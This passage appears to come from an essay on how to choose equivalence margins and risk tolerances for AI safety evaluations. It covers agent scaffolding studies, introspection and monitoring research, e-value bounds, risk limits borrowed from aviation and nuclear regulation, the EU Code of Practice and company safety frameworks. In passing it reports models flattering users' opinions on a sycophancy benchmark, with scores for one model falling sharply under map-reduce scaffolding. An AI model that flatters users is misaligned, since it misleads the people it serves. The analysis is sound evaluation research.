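On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, c is typically 14%, so the formula gives 962 questions for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. These numbers are right for a one-sided rule-out test, but Singh recommends a two-sided equivalence test. With these numbers, the chance of passing is 80% for each side but only about 60% for both. Raising the chance of passing both to 80% takes about 39% more questions, or roughly 3,000 for a margin of 2 points.

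In about 71% of the 1,707 published comparisons, the data could neither show that the difference between the two versions was within the 2-point margin nor detect any difference between them.

### Two points, chosen in advance

Some researchers declare a margin in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether the software around a model changes how safely it behaves. Six models answered questions directly and through three kinds of agent software. ReAct lets a model work in steps and use simple tools. The multi-agent version has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's draft. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. The study produced 60,112 scored answers on four benchmarks.

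Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, arguing that nothing smaller "could plausibly affect a deployment decision". Gringras adds that the models' scores differ by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The first is the right kind of reason, but Gringras doesn't mention asking anyone who makes such decisions. The second is weaker, because the gap between today's models doesn't determine how much harm a difference does.

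The table shows how each kind of software changed the safety score, in percentage points. The figure in brackets is the end of the 90% interval that lies further from zero. If that figure is below the margin, using the software counts as equivalent to asking the model directly.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 (0.7) | −7.6 (8.6) | −8.3 (9.2) |
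| Flattering the user's opinions | +0.3 (1.7) | +2.1 (3.3) | +0.2 (2.1) |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 (1.3) | +4.1 (5.1) | −19.4 (20.5) |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.2 (6.4) | −0.5 (1.2) | +6.7 (8.4) |

Four of the twelve comparisons are equivalent at a margin of 2 points. Gringras also planned to try other margins, and one comparison is equivalent at 1 point, five at 3 points and six at 5 points. Moving the margin from 1 point to 2 therefore changes more results than moving it from 2 to 5.

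The multi-agent version fails the truthfulness comparison only because its answers became more truthful. If only decreases in safety counted as failures, eight of the twelve comparisons would pass with a margin of 2 points.

The fifth comparison to pass, map-reduce on flattery, stayed within the 2-point margin by only 0.07 points. The average change was 0.2 points, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 rose by 18.8. A verdict of "equivalent" would badly mislead somebody about to deploy Opus, whatever the margin, because it applies to an average over models that nobody deploys together.

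### Significant and equivalent at once

Across all four benchmarks, ReAct lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from 0.30 to 1.19. The interval excludes zero, so the fall is statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple tests). The whole interval also lies within the 2-point margin, so ReAct counts as equivalent to asking the model directly. Both results can hold because ReAct very probably lowers safety, and very probably by less than the margin.

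Gringras calls the effect "practically negligible", but that depends on how many people use the system. A fall of this size means about one more unsafe answer in every 133. If real questions resembled the benchmarks, a service answering a million questions a day would give about 7,500 more unsafe answers daily, and the margin would allow up to 20,000. An operator might accept that many extra flattering replies but not that many extra instructions for making a weapon.

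The multi-agent version also scores 0.8 points lower on average, a difference that is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. That average includes a loss of 7.6 points on social bias and a gain of 4.1 on truthfulness, so the overall result is of little use to anyone who cares about bias in particular.

Two points also mean different things at different baselines:

| Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Rise in unsafe answers |
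|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | 100% |
| 90% | 88% | 20% |
| 70% | 68% | 7% |

Gringras recognises the problem and therefore reports each benchmark separately, but keeps the same margin for all of them. A margin of 2 points is far too wide for rare and serious harms. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.5% of prompts could be replaced by one that did so for 2.4%, almost five times as often, and the difference would still be within the margin. An expert asked what difference would change a deployment decision would probably give different numbers for a model that is safe 98% of the time and one that is safe 70% of the time, and asking about both would take only one extra question.

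Gringras put the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the measured safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points. A margin of 2 points is therefore useful only if the test uses the same format and scoring method for both models.

### Reporting the smallest margin that the data support

Researchers can also report the bracketed figures in the first table without choosing a margin. For example, they can report that ReAct changes the bias score by less than 0.7 points, and readers can compare that figure with their own margin.

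*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* sets its margin without asking experts in testing whether a model can tell that researchers have altered its internal computation. It measures how often a model's report ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. The result was about 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of runs. The smallest margin the data support is the upper confidence bound on the advantage over guessing.

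The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.021 points, so the upper bound at the usual 5% error rate is 0.07 + 1.645 × 0.021, or just under 0.11 points. At a stricter error rate of 0.01%, it is 0.15. The data can't exclude an advantage of 0.10 points (p = 0.081), but they do exclude one large enough to matter if the threshold is set at 1 point, or even at 0.2.

Ferrara, who wrote the paper, still judges size, arguing that no monitoring scheme could use a signal that puts one additional case in a thousand in the right order. The bound is so low that few readers will object. A more serious limitation is that it allows only for chance. Ferrara left out pairs for which the models' answers were unreadable. Counting those answers as no evidence of an alteration would have moved the estimate, on a related scale, by 32 times its size and reversed its sign.

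Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over scoring research proposals. In two model families, the old and new versions differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on a set of reference proposals. Giving both versions the same facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06, and the data exclude a narrowing of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang conclude that shared facts are "not a fix". That is fair, but their bound still allows the facts to account for nearly half of the gap. Because they published the bound instead of reporting only "no significant effect", readers can work this out and decide whether it matters.

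### What the guarantee covers

Koobs and Koning provide the theory behind this practice. If the tester fixes the error rate at 5% in advance, the reported bound will be too low at most 5% of the time. They show that whatever a user of the bound decides after seeing it, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that the harm will be no worse than if the true difference equaled the bound. This requires only that harm never decreases as the difference grows.

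This bound requires nothing extra because it is an ordinary confidence limit. But the promise fails if she chooses an error rate after looking at the bounds for several. To allow that, Koobs and Koning use e-values, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the true difference is as large as the margin. An e-value of 20 against a margin is therefore strong evidence that the difference is smaller. The bound for an error rate α is the smallest margin whose e-value is at least 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

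The cost is a wider bound. For a roughly normal estimate d, and an e-value that compares each margin with no difference at all, it is

d + √(d² + 2 × SE² × ln(1/α))

In the invented hacking test, where each model faced 200 separate tasks, the new model did 4 points better with a standard error of 4.9. The bounds would be:

| Error rate | Rate fixed in advance (points) | Rate chosen afterwards (points) |
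|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 10.3 | 15.3 |
| 5% | 12.1 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 15.5 | 19.5 |

A developer that wanted to report a gain of less than 10 points could use the middle column and quietly move to a 20% error rate. With the bounds in the last column, it would have to state an error rate of about 66% before the bound fell to 10. If the estimate stayed at 4 points, bringing the 5% bound back down to 12 would take about three times as many tasks.

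The second guarantee is also weaker than the first. It ensures that the true error rate divided by the stated one averages at most 1 over all the rates the tester might choose, but the bounds she reports at 5% could still be wrong more than 5% of the time. However, e-values from independent studies can be multiplied together, so a regulator could combine a developer's test with an outside laboratory's.

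### A bound or a line

Koobs and Koning want regulators to stop demanding tests against a fixed margin in most cases. They argue that if many decisions depended on a single value, people would not find it so hard to name. This argument is persuasive for decisions that come in degrees, such as how closely to monitor a model. Researchers who report a bound also don't have to defend a number like 2 points, and the bound remains useful if someone later makes a good case for 1 point.

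A low enough bound may even make agreement on a margin unnecessary. Suppose three experts would set the margin for the hacking test at 15, 20 and 40 points. A bound of 12, at an error rate fixed in advance, is below all three margins, so nobody has to decide which expert is right. If the margins were 5, 10 and 40, the bound would be below only the last, and the developer would have to run a larger test or decide which expert to believe.

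Earlier critics of the approach thought it too informal to confirm anything. One pointed out in 2003 that an identical second study would have only an even chance of confirming the first one's bound. Koobs and Koning reply that a method should be judged by how useful it is to the person deciding, and that their bound is at least as useful as a verdict at an arbitrary margin.

Under a capability rule, somebody must still decide whether to switch the safeguards on. That decision needs a number, just as a speed limit does, even though driving does not become dangerous at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. The theory protects the bound from the tester's choice of error rate, but it cannot stop a developer from choosing the margin after seeing the bound. Singh had no product to release and still used measured results as margins, which was enough to turn one doubtful test into five. A developer has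 much stronger reasons to make the same mistake in its own favour. For a rule that triggers safeguards, an imperfect margin of 10 points fixed beforehand is therefore safer than a flawless bound with no margin to compare it with.

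## Who should set the tolerance

A developer that fixes its margin beforehand still needs a source for the number. Experts can forecast how much more likely an attack becomes when a model improves by 10 points. But deciding whether that increase is acceptable is a choice about other people's safety, and most of those people have no say in when a company releases a model.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

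Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. A risk threshold could, for example, cap the added yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1 percentage points. Capability is easier to test, but a capability threshold alone does not show how much risk it allows. A company could set one threshold for hacking and another for biology without noticing that the first allows ten times as much expected harm.

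Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a release goes ahead. Companies can begin this work now, but Koessler and colleagues consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds.

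### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have worked with such limits for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

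Setting a tolerance takes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, as well as engineering. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British rule on transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels sets the limit at 1 in a billion. The rules cover different activities, which may explain part of the gap, but nobody could prove either limit wrong by measurement.

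Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal. Few weighed costs against benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did. They measured benefit by company revenue and took from aviation the amount of benefit that justified one death. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

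Copying a limit from an older technology would make the tolerance for AI much stricter. The government in the epidemic example accepted an extra yearly risk of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the level considered unacceptable for 1,000 deaths under the British transport rule, and the epidemics in Righetti's model kill more than 10,000 people. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the margin for science graduates would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.1, and a rule-out test would need more than 120,000 people in each group. With a limit of 1 in a million, it would need over a billion. A government that wants AI to be as safe as older technologies therefore can't rely on trials of novices for assurance. It would have to rely on safeguards or acknowledge that it accepts more risk from AI than from those technologies.

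A limit also has to cover everyone who adds to the risk. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Similarly, if each of ten AI developers is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, together they could add one percentage point. A developer can't work out its fair share alone, which is a good practical reason for an outside body to set the total.

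### Where facts and values mix

Forecasting can't be cleanly separated from deciding, because some choices that look technical are partly moral. One is the time period. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's planning cycle, but it leaves out harm from a weapon that takes three years to develop. The choice of baseline is another, and so is the choice of unit. Koessler and colleagues want limits in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic's limit on uplift is a ratio, so it does not meet that standard.

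Uncertainty is the hardest case. Righetti's middle estimate gave a margin of 1 point, while his average estimate gave about 0.4. An analyst who reports only the middle estimate has therefore already decided how cautious the government will be, probably without meaning to.

Value judgments also depend on facts. Nobody can sensibly decide how much risk to accept without knowing what the safeguards cost and what people would lose if the model were not released. The committee in the CHART trial needed medical knowledge to decide that milder side effects justified a smaller benefit.

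People who know the limit may also adjust their forecasts to fit it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds create an incentive for artificially low estimates, and suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to manipulate the overall estimate. But whoever combines the answers still sees all of them, so a company should not combine them itself.

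The division can still be useful. Experts can give forecasts for several time periods and baselines, with full ranges, and let an official choose among them. The official may choose badly, but other people can then see the choice and redo the calculation using their own choice.

### What 166 experts thought

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 268 members of an OECD network and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 (43.8%) took part, though many skipped questions. Among those who described themselves, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society.

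| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular arrangement is closest to how OpenAI and Anthropic chose the numbers in their system cards. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (+1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (+1.44). The statement with the most support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56).

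Respondents wanted several kinds of threshold, including capability thresholds, risk thresholds and "red lines", meaning capabilities that no safeguard could make acceptable. They were much less keen on thresholds based on the computing power used in training (+0.28). They agreed only moderately that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges (+0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share for any statement. They had no favourite way to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about +0.6, while the risks people accept in daily life scored −0.02.

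The roughly 25 private-sector respondents were neutral on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08), whereas the others tended to agree (+0.70). This matters for margins because a company that does not derive its capability threshold from a level of risk never has to say what level it accepts.

The OECD also ran an online public consultation with open questions from July to October 2024. Of the 45 participants, 12 (27%) stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds and 8 (18%) stressed consulting the public. More than half (26) said that thresholds based on computing power should not stand alone. One participant objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

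Neither exercise shows what ordinary people would accept. The consultation was open to anyone, but it attracted prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and at least three participants had also answered the survey. The survey's respondents wanted more input from academics (+1.43) than from the people most affected by the risks (+1.04) or the general public (+0.66). Some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a fair worry about forecasting, but a weak reason to exclude people from deciding how much danger they should live with. The survey asked who should set "thresholds" in general, so respondents' support for mixed panels does not show who they thought should do each of the two jobs.

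### The European Union's safety margin

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, but following it is not conclusive proof. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

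A company that signs must "describe and justify" how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the main risks, it must define "measurable" tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When the company applies its criteria, it must include a "safety margin" that accounts for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The sources of risk may change, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers did not get the model to perform at its best. Attackers may also find a way around the safeguards.

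Unlike a margin of practical significance, this safety margin is a buffer between a measured result and a limit, so it helps determine the tolerance. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60%. Experts think better software around the model could add 5 points after release, and past tests have understated models' best scores by up to 8 points. Adding the two gives a buffer of 13 points, so the company would act at 47%. If the errors are independent and unlikely to be at their worst together, the company could instead use the square root of 5² + 8², a buffer of about 9 points, and act at 51%.

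The European Code in effect lets companies choose the acceptable level of risk, provided they explain their choice. It requires only that the safety margin "be appropriate for the systemic risk", and it doesn't specify a calculation or an acceptable level of risk. A company may give its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". Expert interviews and panels are optional ways to gather information. The company must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but it need not give them any influence.

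There is a case for leaving the number out of the Code. One written in July 2025 might have looked wrong within a year, and the Code already requires companies to give the EU's AI Office details of their safety margins before releasing a model. Officials can therefore compare companies' margins and ask why they differ. Whether they do so depends on having enough skilled staff, and the Code's drafting chairs supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

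Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed. Signing commits them to having reasons for their limits, so the next step is to check what reasons they have published.

### What companies have written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

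The companies did especially badly at stating how much risk they accept. All twelve scored below 25% on this, and none gave a limit that combined a probability with a severity. xAI came fairly close for misuse, naming more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it gave no probability. The probability matters because accepting 100 deaths once a year is a very different policy from accepting 100 deaths once in 10,000 years.

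No company described a process for choosing how much risk to accept. On seeking outside guidance or public input about that choice, every company except Google DeepMind scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds, and none showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within its limit.

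Some policies also measure a developer's risk against that of its competitors. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Each company's contribution may be small, but if all of them reason this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

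The assessment has limits. The criteria come from SaferAI, which also helped to write the policy of one of the companies, G42. The scores cover only the policies, so they leave out work that a company reported elsewhere, such as OpenAI's survey of 14 outside experts for its biology thresholds. A low score therefore means that a company has not committed itself in writing, but its staff may take more care than the policy requires. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored.

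The law may even discourage developers from committing to specific numbers. In California, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own published policy. A broken promise to act at a score of 47% is much easier to prove than a failure to act on a "meaningful" increase in risk. Unless regulators also demand numbers, cautious lawyers will advise developers to leave them out.

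### Fixing the number in advance

Like Gekker and colleagues, Koessler and colleagues want limits fixed in advance, because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. xAI's draft policy, for example, contained specific capability thresholds, but the final policy, published in August 2025, did not. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason for the change, but Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

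The obvious objection is that knowledge changes. A threshold chosen two years ago may rest on a test that has since proved too easy, or on a theory of attack that nobody now believes. Holding a company to that threshold could impose pointless safeguards or let through a danger that nobody had foreseen. The survey's respondents strongly agreed that thresholds should be updated periodically (+1.47).

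Keeping the two judgements separate partly answers this objection. Suppose a government accepts an extra risk of 0.1 percentage points, and experts estimate that each extra point of novice success adds 0.1 points of risk. The margin is then 1 point. If the experts lower their estimate to 0.05 after a new trial, the margin becomes 2 points and nobody has to bear more risk than before. A company could get the same margin by raising the acceptable risk to 0.2 points, but that would double the extra risk to everyone else. Publishing both numbers lets readers see which one changed.

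A company could still look for experts who will say 0.05. One safeguard is to let a stricter margin take effect at once but apply a looser one only to the next model, after a new forecast by people who have not seen that model's results. This would delay the release of some harmless models, though usually only by months. The EU's Code is more permissive. Companies must reassess their policies at least every 12 months, but they may also update them at other times "as appropriate". The Code's rules on updates do not stop a company from moving a tier after a worrying test and before the release, as long as it records how and why it made the change and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.
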